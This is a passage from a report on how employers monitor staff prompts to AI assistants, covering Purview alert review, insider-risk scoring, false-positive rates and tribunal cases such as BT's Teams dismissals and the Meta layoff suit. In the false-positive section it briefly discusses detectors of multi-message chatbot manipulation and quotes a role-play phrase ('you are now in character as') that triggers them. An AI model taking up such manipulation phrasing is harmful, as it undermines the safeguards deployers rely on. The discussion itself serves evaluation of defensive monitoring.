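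A large employer couldn't easily keep reading everything. A policy holds at most 1 million messages or 100 GB, and Purview switches it off when it reaches either limit. If 5,000 workers each send ten prompts a day, that makes 100,000 messages, because Purview lists prompts and answers separately, and the policy fills up in ten working days. The administrator can copy the policy and start again, but somebody still has to read the messages. An office of 20 people working at the same rate would need about ten years to reach a million. Reading everything is therefore most practical in small workplaces, where reviewers are also most likely to know the people whose prompts they read.

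When a prompt matches a policy, the reviewer sees its full text. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, the reviewer may also see details such as the condition that caused the match and a rating of the message's mood as positive, negative or neutral. Microsoft advises reviewers to look at negative messages first. That makes sense for threats in Teams, but with a chatbot it could move a worker who is merely fed up towards the front of the queue. The reviewer can also open a timeline of the worker's other matches over the past 30 days.

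The reviewer then chooses what to do:

- close the match, or mark it as a mistake if a trained classifier caused it
- tag it as compliant, noncompliant or questionable
- email the worker a warning
- run an automated process that notifies the worker's manager
- pass it to another reviewer
- open an eDiscovery case, which starts a formal investigation

Opening a case takes little effort. Purview fills in the worker's name. The reviewer can add up to 100 messages and needs no extra permission to manage the case.

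Purview also stores a copy of each match, separate from the original chat, for one year by default and up to seven years if the employer chooses.

### How the insider-risk score works

Communication Compliance deals with individual messages, but another Purview tool, Insider Risk Management, combines a worker's flagged activities into an insider-risk score. The score is supposed to show how likely the worker is to leak data or do other damage, deliberately or by accident.

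The activities that can count towards the score, which Microsoft calls indicators, are off until an administrator selects them. According to Microsoft, the tool then usually starts scoring a worker only after a trigger, such as a resignation date from the human resources system or a serious data loss alert. Since 2025, the trigger can also be the worker's use of AI, such as a risky prompt, according to Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management* (2025).

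Some triggers have nothing to do with data. Microsoft says one policy template, "Data leaks by risky users", can start scoring people after a poor performance review or a change in job level. Employers can add AI indicators to the same template, so two colleagues could type the same prompt and have it count only against the one with the bad review. Five messages in 24 hours that a classifier rates as threatening, harassing or discriminatory can also be a trigger.

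The "Risky AI usage" template covers visits to AI websites, as well as prompts and answers that contain sensitive information. To use it, the employer has to install a browser extension on workers' devices. Microsoft also recommends connecting the human resources system so that the tool can identify workers who are about to leave.

Microsoft (2026) names four AI indicators for which employers can choose the apps to monitor. Two cover risky prompts entered in Copilot or in other AI apps connected to the company, and two cover sensitive responses received from those apps. A worker's score can therefore rise if they ask Copilot an innocent question and it replies with confidential salary data. An investigator may well want to know about this, but it is at least as likely to reveal a mistake in the company's file permissions as a problem with the worker.

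How much an activity adds to the score depends on how often it happens in a day. Microsoft gives an example for SharePoint events, with thresholds of 10, 20 and 30. Fewer than 10 events barely affect the score and tend not to produce an alert, while 30 or more tend to produce a severe one. Employers can set their own thresholds or let Purview suggest some based on the past ten days of activity.

Certain facts about the worker can then raise the score further:

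- more activity than is usual for that person
- a past case that ended in a finding that they broke a policy
- membership of a group that the employer has marked as a priority
- being a "potential high impact user", for example because they handle more sensitive files than others, hold a senior position or manage many people

The tool can also compare the amount of data a worker has sent out over 30 days with the amount sent by colleagues in similar jobs. Microsoft's guide to these settings explains what raises a score but gives no formula, so a worker or a works council (a body that represents staff) couldn't use it to recalculate a score.

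Purview's Insider Risk Management can count serious data loss alerts from email and stored files, but not from Copilot or software on the device. If Purview blocks the customer service worker from pasting the card number, that alert doesn't raise the score this way, though the AI indicators might still detect the attempt.

Purview creates one alert per person and adds later findings to it, according to Microsoft's *Investigate Insider Risk Management activities*. An analyst can dismiss the alert or confirm it and open a case. Staff who handle data loss, security threats and Communication Compliance may also see summaries of a worker's insider-risk activity, a feature introduced by Microsoft (2025).

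### When the score changes what a worker can do

A feature called Adaptive Protection uses the score to tighten or relax a worker's restrictions automatically. It sorts people into minor, moderate and elevated risk. Under the standard definitions in Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection*, a worker reaches the elevated level after one high-severity alert or three high-severity sequences, which are chains of related actions such as downloading a file and then sending it outside the company. A worker reaches the moderate level after one medium-severity alert or two serious transfers of data.

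In an example from Microsoft, workers at the elevated risk level can't upload certain files to restricted cloud services, copy their contents to the clipboard or a USB stick, or print them. For workers at lower levels, Purview only records these actions. Similar rules can apply to AI tools. According to Microsoft's *Deploy One-Click DLP and IRM Policies from DSPM for AI*, an elevated-risk worker who pastes sensitive text into an AI app is blocked, sometimes with the option to override, while a lower-risk colleague may face fewer restrictions.

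The level lasts seven days by default, and employers can extend this to as long as 30. Meeting the criteria again restarts the period. Normally the level also ends when an analyst dismisses the alert, so a worker wrongly rated as risky may have to wait for an analyst to do that. While a worker is at the elevated level, Purview also keeps a copy of anything they delete from their email or file storage for 120 days.

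Employers have to turn some of this on themselves. Microsoft's quick setup starts the new data loss rules in test mode, which records what they would have blocked. It also bases the risk level on a selection of ordinary office activities at first, so prompts affect it only if the employer adds AI indicators or a policy that uses them.

### Who can see the worker's name

By default, Purview shows many reviewers codes instead of names. In Microsoft's example, Grace Taylor becomes AnonIS8-988. Microsoft says this pseudonymisation helps prevent bias and conflicts of interest. Authorised people can reverse it.

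Whether reviewers see an employee's real name depends on the tool and the reviewer's role. In Communication Compliance, Analysts see codes instead of names, but Investigators always see real names, according to Microsoft. In Insider Risk Management, both groups see codes by default. Since May 2026, analysts there have also been able to read the prompts and answers behind an alert while the name stays hidden (Microsoft, 2026). An analyst with the right permission can then reveal the name.

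The text of a prompt may identify the worker anyway. Someone who asks Copilot to improve their self-appraisal has probably included their job, projects and perhaps their name. The code protects a worker who pasted a card number much better than one who asked for advice about a dispute with a manager.

An administrator can also turn the codes off, which reveals the names of everyone with a current or past match. Purview logs what administrators do, and by default different people write policies and investigate alerts. But an employer can give one person both roles, and the log is useful only if someone else checks it.

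Even when Purview replaces names with codes, Microsoft says that real names still appear inside files, in the details of an activity, and on the dashboard of the Triage Agent, an optional AI tool that ranks insider-risk alerts for analysts. According to Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management* (2026), the agent also gives analysts the worker's role, last working date and history of alerts. In July 2026 Microsoft was merging the agent's alerts into the ordinary list, according to Petri's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management Gets New Unified Alert Experience*. This could change who sees the names.

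A worker's real name also appears when an analyst exports an insider-risk alert to eDiscovery, so that investigators can connect the alert to the worker's other records. An alert exported as a spreadsheet file keeps the codes.

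## How often are the flags wrong?

A detector that rarely flags harmless prompts can still produce mostly false flags, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber real violations. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the software flags, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1% even if most of the flags are wrong.

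### An illustration with assumed numbers

An employer whose 10,000 staff each send 20 prompts a day has 200,000 prompts to check. If one prompt in 1,000 breaks a policy, there are 200 violations a day, and a detector that catches 90% of them flags 180. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 199,800 harmless prompts, it adds 1,998 false flags. Reviewers then receive 2,178 flags a day, of which only 180, or about 8%, are correct.

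The same detector's flags would be right much more often at an employer where violations were more common. If one prompt in 100 broke a policy, about 48% of flags would be correct, and if only one in 10,000 did, fewer than 1% would be. Few employers can know their own violation rate, since they would have to read a random sample of prompts, including unflagged ones.

A lower false-positive rate helps a great deal, as the table shows. The detector still catches 180 violations a day in every row.

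| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Precision | False flags per innocent worker per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,998 | 8% | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 47% | 5 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 90% | 0.5 | 39% |

The last two columns assume 250 working days, so each worker sends 5,000 prompts a year. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the chance that all 5,000 pass, if they are all harmless, is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61%. The other 39% of innocent workers get at least one false flag. Nine in ten flags the security team sees would be correct, but roughly 3,900 innocent workers would have been flagged by the end of the year.

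The 39% figure is also based on the assumption that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who works with long reference numbers every day will trigger a card-number detector repeatedly, while a colleague who drafts speeches may never trigger it. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) gives a small example of this from another field. Its scam detector wrongly flagged 5 of 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams. Wrong-number messages were the main source of these errors, while none of the nine genuine approaches from recruiters were flagged. If errors at work cluster in the same way, fewer than 39% of innocent workers would get a false flag, but some of them would get many.

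A detector's flags are more often wrong when attacks are rare, and published results can hide this. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector for people who try to manipulate a chatbot over several messages. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Of the conversations it flagged, 81.5% were attacks, but about one conversation in 18 in the test was an attack. If one in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would mean that only about 7% of flagged conversations were attacks.

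### Personal data

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) has the test closest to real chatbot use. Hsu and Berlin, who both work on AI security at Cisco, compared four detectors, including their own. They ran the detectors on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT chats that users had agreed to share. For each kind of personal data, they adjusted every detector until it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured how much of the personal data in two sets of synthetic text the detectors still caught.

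On one test set, Cisco's detector caught 98% of the examples with card numbers, NVIDIA's caught 69% and one from the company Fastino caught 57%. On the other set, all three caught at least 97%. A detector's score on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, and neither set consisted of office prompts.

The 0.1% limit is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to each kind of data separately. Cisco's detector looks for 12 kinds, including phone numbers, passport numbers and bank details. If it never wrongly flagged the same conversation for more than one kind, it could wrongly flag as many as 1.2% of conversations. At that rate, about 93% of flags in the illustration above would be wrong.

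Researchers don't always agree on which flags are wrong. The original labels in one of the synthetic sets treat a reminder to bring "your YV9022888" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the text under stricter definitions that usually require some supporting context. Their detector caught 92% of Social Security numbers when they scored it against the new labels, but 24% when they scored the same output against the original ones. An employer comparing two vendors' accuracy figures may therefore see a difference that comes from how each vendor defines sensitive data.

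Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, used 32 benchmarks to test a free OpenAI model that finds personal data. On English customer-support text, the nearest match to the customer service worker's complaint, the model caught 84% of the personal data, but only 46% of its flags were correct. Uppala warns engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance, meaning the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of harmless text that gets flagged. That share was higher on medical and legal text, where only 32% and 31% of flags were correct.

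The scoring behind these figures counts some useful flags as errors. Uppala counted a flag as wrong if it began or ended even one character away from the labelled data, which would hardly matter to a reviewer. According to Hsu and Berlin, the medical and legal benchmark counts details as personal only when they belong to the author of the text, so a correct flag on somebody else's phone number would count as an error. But ordinary office prompts presumably contain much less personal data than the benchmarks, which would lower precision in the workplace.

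Many of the mistakes are mundane:

- **Dates.** Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, was right about dates of birth only 51% of the time in a test on 1,124 queries in *SurrogateShield* (2026), because it flags any date. Dates also caused 44.5% of the OpenAI model's false flags in a test on 100 synthetic examples in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026).
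- **Ordinary numbers.** Presidio's precision was only 23% to 25% on maths tutoring chats in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), because it mistook the maths for identifiers. An accountant's prompts might well cause the same problem.
- **Phone numbers.** *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes a search of a huge text collection with pattern detectors. From a hand-checked sample, the researchers estimated that about 22% of the flagged phone numbers were real, against 77% of the email addresses.
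- **Business details.** *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares Presidio with detectors from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 1,773 documents. Those that look for addresses and phone numbers can't tell a person's home from their employer's office. They also differed widely in what they missed: Presidio found 97% of the documents containing Social Security numbers, and Microsoft's cloud service found 70%.

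Presidio's results show what happens when software can judge a number only by its form, though they don't measure how often Purview, a separate product, errs. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) includes two test sentences that a person can tell apart at once. The same twelve digits are part of a payment card number in one and a count of pen strokes in an artwork in the other.

Language models can use that context too. In the tutoring study, telling the models about the mathematical setting cut false flags by as much as 90%, and they still caught about as much real personal data as Presidio. This suggests checking prompts with a language model could spare workers many false flags, but it would also send more of their text through another AI system.

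When personal data appears in text that isn't in English, detectors seem mainly to miss violations. Hsu and Berlin's detector caught every card, tax and Social Security number in the English examples with undisputed labels, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. Other detectors sometimes found the data but put it in the wrong category. Fastino's labeled a card number in a German sentence as a phone number, which would matter at an employer that blocks card numbers but only records phone numbers.

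### Test passwords, security work and fiction

Developers often paste code into AI assistants, and code contains a lot of harmless text that looks like a password. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes a scan of 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects. One scanner raised ten alerts, all false. Six came from a template that showed users where to put their name and password, three were passwords in worked examples, and one was a technical constant. Two other widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, raised six to seven times as many alerts per thousand lines. The researchers stress that four projects are too few to give a general rate, and the scan covered files rather than prompts.

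Test data can also cause false alerts. The standard test card number has the right format and passes the checksum, so a developer who asks an assistant to debug a payment form could trigger an alert without using any customer's data. If the developer calls it a card number in the prompt, even a detector that looks for supporting words may flag it.

Some monitoring software also looks for attempts to get around an AI system's rules. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compares three such detectors on 1,805 harmless prompts, 1,000 of which came from a set designed to provoke needless refusals. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, rejected 33 of the 1,805 prompts (1.83%), while the other two detectors rejected three and one. Those two rejected fewer partly because their rules are more permissive, and Llama Guard stopped more of the real attacks. An employer can usually reduce false flags only by accepting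 more missed violations.

A security engineer may have to type real attacks into the company's own chatbot to test whether it resists them. A flag on such a prompt would correctly identify the text as an attack but wrongly implicate the engineer in misuse. No detector can distinguish authorized testing from misuse using the prompt alone, so the employer would have to tell the software, or at least the reviewers, which workers do this testing as part of their job.

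Fiction and role-play can look like attacks too. The 121 false flags in *Peak + Accumulation* came from conversations containing phrases such as "you are now in character as", from discussions of what AI can do, and from stories with authority figures. Office workers have ordinary reasons to write this way. A trainer might ask the assistant to play an angry customer so that new staff can practise.

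Employers that search for unsanctioned AI tools face the same difficulty with software. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested ways of finding AI agents on a Windows computer. Two rules that relied only on behaviour, such as a program connecting to an outside service and running commands, flagged every harmless program that behaved like an agent. Their own detector, which also checks which service the program contacts, flagged none of them. The test shows why behaviour alone is not enough, but it used 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads on one workstation, so it doesn't give a rate that employers could rely on.

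### Harassment, quoted abuse and dialect

An HR officer might paste a complaint into Copilot and ask for a summary. If the complaint quotes a manager's insult to a colleague, the prompt contains abusive language even though the officer has not abused anyone. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, as the officer does here.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers could tell hateful statements from replies that argued against them, often by repeating them. The classifiers wrongly marked between 4% and 26% of these replies as hate speech. GPT-4, the best overall, got about 9% wrong, and instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors. These models are long out of date and today's probably do better, but many employers may still run older, cheaper classifiers.

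False-positive rates vary widely across commercial services and datasets. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five services that rate text for hate and abuse. The false-positive rate ranged from 1.2% for Google's Perspective on one dataset to 76.8% for another Google service on a different one. OpenAI's service ranged from 5.6% to 41.1%. They ran the tests in 2024 on public datasets in which half the text was hateful and much of the rest discussed the same groups of people. Office prompts should produce far fewer errors. The study didn't test the classifiers in Purview.

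The reason for the errors is more worrying for employers than the exact rates. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often reacted to words for groups of people, such as "black". In one test on texts about Jewish people, a Google service rated 385 of 400 as toxic, although only 200 were. If workplace classifiers have the same weakness, they could flag a staff network for Muslim or gay employees for writing about its members, or someone who asks an assistant for help with reporting discrimination.

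Dialect can have a similar effect. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work that found features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate-speech ratings than features of white speakers' English. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examines reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The researchers gave eight AI systems 300 social media posts that members of the relevant communities had already judged. The systems' agreement with those judgments was close to chance, and it was lowest for language that Black communities had reclaimed.

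WildGuard, a model designed mainly to screen conversations with AI, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. Chance and Chang also tried telling the systems what reclaimed language is. This lowered ShieldGemma's scores for harmless and hateful posts alike, so it flagged fewer innocent people mainly because it had become more lenient. Few workers put slurs in prompts to an office assistant, and the models in this study were old by the time it appeared. Still, the results give reason to doubt that an employer can fix a biased classifier by rewriting its policy.

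### What vendors say, and what nobody has published

Vendors rarely give enough detail to check their accuracy claims. In Anthropic's list of connected products, the data security company Cyera advertises "95%-precision data classification", with no description of the test. Even if the figure is accurate, it may not hold for another employer's prompts, because precision depends on how common violations are. A detector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000 would have 95% precision on a test set where one prompt in 50 is a violation, but 47% in the illustration above, where one in 1,000 is. To reach 95% there, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 21,000.

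There are no public figures for how often any vendor's prompt monitoring is wrong in a real workplace, how many alerts a typical employer gets from staff prompts, how long reviewers spend on each alert, or how error rates differ between native speakers and people writing in a second language. Employers may already have some of this data, because their reviewers close false matches every day. If an employer published the share of flags its reviewers rejected, its staff would learn more from that than from any benchmark.

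### What reviewers correct and what they miss

Human review can remove many false flags. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes a search for personal data on web pages linked in text messages. Software built on a language model raised 1,916 flags on the visible pages, and human reviewers confirmed 553 (29%). They confirmed only 148 of 1,958 flags (8%) in the data behind the pages. The model kept flagging companies' contact details despite instructions to ignore them.

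Reviewers are good at spotting mistaken flags when the mistake is visible in the text, such as a flag on a company's switchboard number, a test password, a chapter of a novel or a quotation in a complaint. They do worse when the answer isn't in the text. The reviewers in that study disagreed mainly over what should count as the user's data and whether an item belonged to the user at all. A workplace reviewer may likewise be unable to tell whether a client had agreed to share a document, and would have to ask the worker.

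Judging how serious a disclosure is can be harder still. In *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting personal information, raw agreement on how sensitive each item was reached 90.5%, but the score corrected for chance agreement was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If workplace reviewers are as inconsistent, the rating a worker's flag gets may depend on who reviews it.

Reviewing the 2,178 daily flags in the first row of the table would take 36 hours at one minute each, or the full working day of about five people. Since 92% of those flags are false, a tired reviewer who closed every one unread would usually be right, but would miss all 180 real violations. Gelman and colleagues warn that excessive alerts may hide meaningful signs of insider threats, and they list this as a gap in the research. Security staff seem to care about the volume. In a Microsoft-commissioned survey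 of more than 1,700 data security professionals, 86% of leaders preferred integrated platforms to separate tools, and fewer alerts was among their reasons (Bothra, 2026, *Secure data as AI scales*). Microsoft sells such a platform, and the published summary gives no false-alarm rate.

Reviewers may trust a more accurate detector too much. When nine flags in ten are correct, reviewers have good reason to trust the next one, and the remaining false flags are probably the most convincing ones. For example, a reviewer could confirm a flag on realistic but invented customer records without asking where they came from. How often this happens with prompts is unknown. Review also comes too late for a worker whose prompt the software has already blocked, and it doesn't catch violations that the software never flagged.

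## What happens to workers who are flagged?

Reviewers probably close most flags without the worker ever finding out. A few flags may lead to a worker losing their job. The best public evidence comes from disputes over Teams messages, emails and web browsing, because hardly any disputes over prompts have become public.

### From the flag to the outcome

Suppose the software flags a card number that a customer service worker pasted into an AI assistant. A reviewer reads the prompt and either closes the flag or passes it to a manager or investigator, who should interview the worker before anyone decides on a penalty. The employer can then drop the matter, arrange training, give a warning, restrict the worker's use of AI or dismiss them. Many employers also allow an appeal.

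In some jobs, a regulator can learn of the incident. US brokerages have to tell FINRA why a registered broker left, usually within 30 days, so a broker's next firm could find out about a dismissal over a prompt.

The interview is the best chance to catch a false positive that the reviewer missed, because the worker may know something the prompt doesn't contain, for example that the security team had asked for a test. An appeal is a weaker check if the manager who hears it starts from a colleague's written conclusions.

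Some restrictions take effect before any of these checks. Purview's Adaptive Protection can stop a worker from pasting text into AI apps once their insider-risk score is high enough. If the employer doesn't consider this discipline, nobody will interview the worker about it.

A past finding against a worker raises their insider-risk score, so one wrongly confirmed flag could draw more attention to everything they type afterwards and make the next flag look worse.

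### Is there a documented case about prompts?

In September 2026, Illingworth wrote that nobody had yet shown an employer reading what a worker typed into an enterprise AI tool and disciplining them for it. The claim is plausible, as the closest British and Australian rulings concern Teams, Slack, email and browsing rather than AI tools. It is less certain for the United States, Germany and Canada, because the cases Illingworth discusses are British.

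The claim also excludes public chatbots, penalties for using AI too little, and anything an employer and a worker settled in private.

Lawyers still write about dismissal for uploading company documents to an unapproved AI tool as something that could happen. *Hasta la vista, confidentiality* (Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues, August 2026) explains when an Australian employer might dismiss someone for this, but names nobody who has lost a job this way. It does discuss Baker, a computing academic who uploaded emails and meeting records to ChatGPT to prepare a case against his university. He told the tribunal about the uploads and won.

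### A football nickname at BT

British Telecommunications (BT) dismissed twelve people at its contact centre in Dundee, Scotland, after its investigators searched Teams messages. One of them, customer service adviser Jack Caird, challenged his dismissal at an employment tribunal, a court for workplace disputes. The tribunal's judgment, *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, describes almost every step from the search to the appeal. Microsoft Purview's tools for searching and reviewing Teams messages also work on Copilot prompts, so an employer could easily handle prompts in the same way.

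In January 2025, BT received a report that staff at the centre were misusing Teams. Its investigators went through about three months of messages, looking for language that seemed to be of concern, and interviewed nobody. They picked out three chats that involved Caird:

- Someone wished a colleague a happy birthday, and Caird added "arab bastard".
- Caird shared an email about Islamophobia Awareness Month and made a cynical remark about it lasting a whole month. A colleague replied "wanna bomb it".
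- Caird said he might visit Auschwitz during a trip to Poland, and a colleague made a joke about bringing back a pair of shoes.

The birthday message looked racist but wasn't. Supporters of Dundee United, one of Dundee's two football clubs, are known as "the Arabs". The colleague supported United and Caird supported the other club. A search for offensive words could not have picked up that context. Caird did accept that "bastard" was out of place in a work chat and apologised for it.

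Caird's line manager could have cleared this up quickly by asking him to explain the messages. Instead, he showed them to Caird in a 15-minute video call and suspended him. Two days later, the manager recommended treating the case as gross misconduct, the most serious kind, based on the messages alone, although BT's procedure required him to hear Caird's explanation first.

Caird got his first chance to explain at the disciplinary hearing on 31 January. The manager who ran it already knew the nickname and dropped that allegation, but he didn't mention this in his written decision. He dismissed Caird on 12 February over the remark about the awareness month and for not reporting his colleagues' comments. The letter calling Caird to the hearing hadn't mentioned a failure to report or the Auschwitz chat.

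The manager who heard the appeal revived the false allegation. Although the colleague confirmed the nickname in an interview, the manager found that the phrase was a serious breach of BT's policies. If the first manager had written down why he rejected the allegation, the second might have been less likely to revive it. Similarly, when employers review prompts, a reviewer who closes a flag without giving a reason leaves the next one with only the suspicious text.

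The tribunal ruled in November 2025 that the dismissal was unfair and awarded Caird £10,926. The manager who dismissed him testified that without the colleagues' comments, he would probably have treated the remark about the awareness month as ordinary misconduct. He also admitted that BT's policies didn't tell staff that failing to report a colleague could itself be misconduct.

AI also played a small part in the case. The appeal manager recorded the hearing and used Copilot to turn the transcript into summary notes, and the tribunal received the notes but not the transcript. A summary could leave out a detail that clears a worker. Asking an AI tool whether someone is guilty would be a much bigger risk, and the lawyers Rhodes and Hornsey (2026) warn that it could make a dismissal unfair.

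### Angry messages taken literally

BT dismissed Kasam Khokhar and Lynsey Miller, who worked for the same contact centre, for gross misconduct, apparently after the same search. Both worked remotely and used Teams to talk to their team. A colleague posted an angry message about another colleague, in words that implied violence if taken literally, and the two replied in support, according to PJH Law's *In Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc*. BT alleged that their messages "could be deemed as inciting violence", according to HR Grapevine's *BT duo accused of 'inciting violence' against colleague in Teams chat* (2026).

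Two BT staff members fired over chat remarks won their case at the Employment Tribunal, *Mr K Khokhar and Ms L Miller v British Telecommunications plc* (2026). Illingworth reports awards of £26,396 and £31,553 and quotes the judge's finding that the managers "had approached matters with a completely closed mind". *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks* (Vioque, 2026) reports that BT hadn't trained the two on how to use the platform properly.

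The search had correctly identified violent language, but BT's managers misjudged its tone. Tone would be even harder to judge in a prompt. If a worker types "I could kill my manager" into Copilot and then asks for help with a polite email, managers cannot ask other participants whether they took the remark seriously, as they could with a group chat.

If Khokhar and Miller were among the twelve, tribunals have found at least three of those dismissals unfair. Some of the other nine may have been fair, and in others the worker may have settled or decided not to bring a claim.

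### When the worker did break a rule

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reportedly uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The uploads set off internal security alerts, and the Department of Homeland Security reviewed whether they had exposed government information. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* attributes this account to four department officials and a January 2026 Politico report.

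Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala about the uploads the following month, citing reports that the acting director had reviewed them with senior officials. If the reports are right, the alerts worked as intended. But the case is a poor guide to what would happen to a junior employee, because Gottumukkala was in charge of the organisation whose alerts he set off.

Rulings on other leaks give some idea of how a tribunal might treat a worker who pasted client data into a public chatbot. Baker McKenzie's *Fair dismissal despite dismissing manager not meeting employee* describes a British case in which an appeal tribunal upheld the dismissal of a National Bank of Greece employee for a serious privacy breach involving client data. The manager who dismissed her had never met her to discuss it, but the dismissal was still fair because nobody disputed the facts and she had had an opportunity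 to explain.

Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, upheld the dismissal of a senior manager who had moved confidential and legally privileged information out of the employer's control, according to HRD's *Manager loses job over data transfer during redundancy period*. The Commission considered it "somewhat besides the point" that the manager never used the material for anything else. By that reasoning, a senior employee could lose their job for pasting a client file into a public chatbot, even if no outsider read it.

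Another Australian case had the opposite outcome. An Amazon employee had emailed confidential documents to a private address, and the Commission decided that any breach was "minor and caused no damage to Amazon", according to HR Leader. It also found that banter on Slack, a workplace messaging service, was no reason to dismiss him. He complained that he couldn't answer the allegation about the documents without seeing them. A worker accused over a prompt could have the same problem if the employer had already cut off access to the account.

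Lawyers have less room for error, because their clients' documents are often legally privileged. In 2026, Britain's Upper Tribunal considered a solicitor's use of AI tools to help draft letters or summarise decisions from the Home Office, the interior ministry. Tughans' *AI in employment disputes* cites the ruling as a warning that client letters can lose their privilege if they are put into a tool like ChatGPT.

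Silvapulle and colleagues contrast asking ChatGPT to fix the grammar of a document that contains nothing confidential with uploading a whole investigation report containing allegations about several colleagues. How harsh a penalty should be also depends on what the employer did beforehand. They think an employer has a stronger case if it clearly banned such uploads, trained its staff and told them which tools to use. Its case is weaker if it had no AI policy, or if staff had unrestricted access to the chatbot on a work laptop and reasonably thought they were allowed to use it.

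An employer that records violations without raising them with the worker may therefore weaken its case. If the software recorded the customer service worker pasting card numbers for six months and nobody mentioned it, the worker could argue that the company seemed to accept the practice.

Workers in a dispute with their employer are at particular risk. Someone who feels bullied might upload company emails to a chatbot and ask for help with a complaint. If the employer then disciplines them for the upload, the discipline can look like punishment for complaining. Silvapulle and colleagues advise employers to be able to show that their concern about the AI use arose independently of the complaint, and to consider investigating the two separately. Keeping the two apart would be hard with an enterprise tool, because a reviewer who opened the prompt would discover the complaint and the upload together.

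A flag can also be accurate and still not justify dismissal. In *Miss A Lanuszka v Accountancy MK Services Limited*, an accountant challenged her dismissal by a small British firm, which had relied on spyware to show personal internet use during working hours. She won at the Employment Tribunal, according to Herrington Carmichael's *Clicking Into Trouble*, which concludes that a dismissal has to be proportionate and follow a proper investigation, whatever the surveillance shows. An employer that dismissed a worker over holiday plans in their Copilot history would probably face the same objection.

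### Scores that keep running during leave

Usage analytics might harm a worker who has never been flagged. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it had used AI systems to choose whom to lay off and that people who had taken medical, parental or family leave were more likely to be chosen. Meta was laying off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, including the 26 who sued. All 26 had taken leave that the law forbids employers to hold against them, according to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000 layoffs* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026).

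The complaint alleges that Meta's tools included dashboards of AI token use. The dashboards sorted staff by how far they had adopted AI, into categories such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled", according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). The plaintiffs also describe a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browsing history, according to Wiessner's Reuters analysis (2026). That score could include what people typed to an AI assistant, but the allegation about AI use is mainly about how much they used it.

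The plaintiffs say Meta kept these measures running while people were on leave, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*. One plaintiff says her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system treated the time away as a gap, according to Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an employer ranks staff by the tokens they use over 26 weeks, and two colleagues each use a million tokens in every week they work. One works throughout and reaches 26 million. The other takes 12 weeks of parental leave and reaches 14 million, 46% less. The parent ranks lower even though every count is correct, and even if nobody intends any harm.

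Dividing each total by the weeks worked would make the two colleagues' figures equal again, but it wouldn't help someone whose disability slows them down while they are at work, which is also part of the complaint. An employer could avoid both problems by using usage counts only to manage licences and costs, not to make decisions about individuals.

Meta denies the allegations. It says people, not AI, made the decisions, and that workers' AI usage played no part in dismissals or performance reviews. Some of the alleged conduct wouldn't need software. One plaintiff says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs.

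The court hasn't found that Meta did what the plaintiffs allege. The plaintiffs had asked it to order Meta to keep them employed while they pursued their claims in arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. On 17 July, the judge, William Orrick, refused an emergency order because they had no evidence to rebut Meta's account. "They were not in the rooms where it happened," he wrote. According to Holland & Hart, he still thought the case raised serious questions. He also left open the possibility of a longer-lasting order if the plaintiffs came back with evidence (Manatt, *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*). Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that, at a hearing on 24 August, he said they were unlikely to win that order either and could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs in arbitration.

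If the allegations are true, a reviewer checking individual records might never have noticed anything wrong. Someone would see the unfairness only by comparing people who had taken leave with people who hadn't, and only Meta has the data to do that for the whole company.

### Why harm may stay hidden

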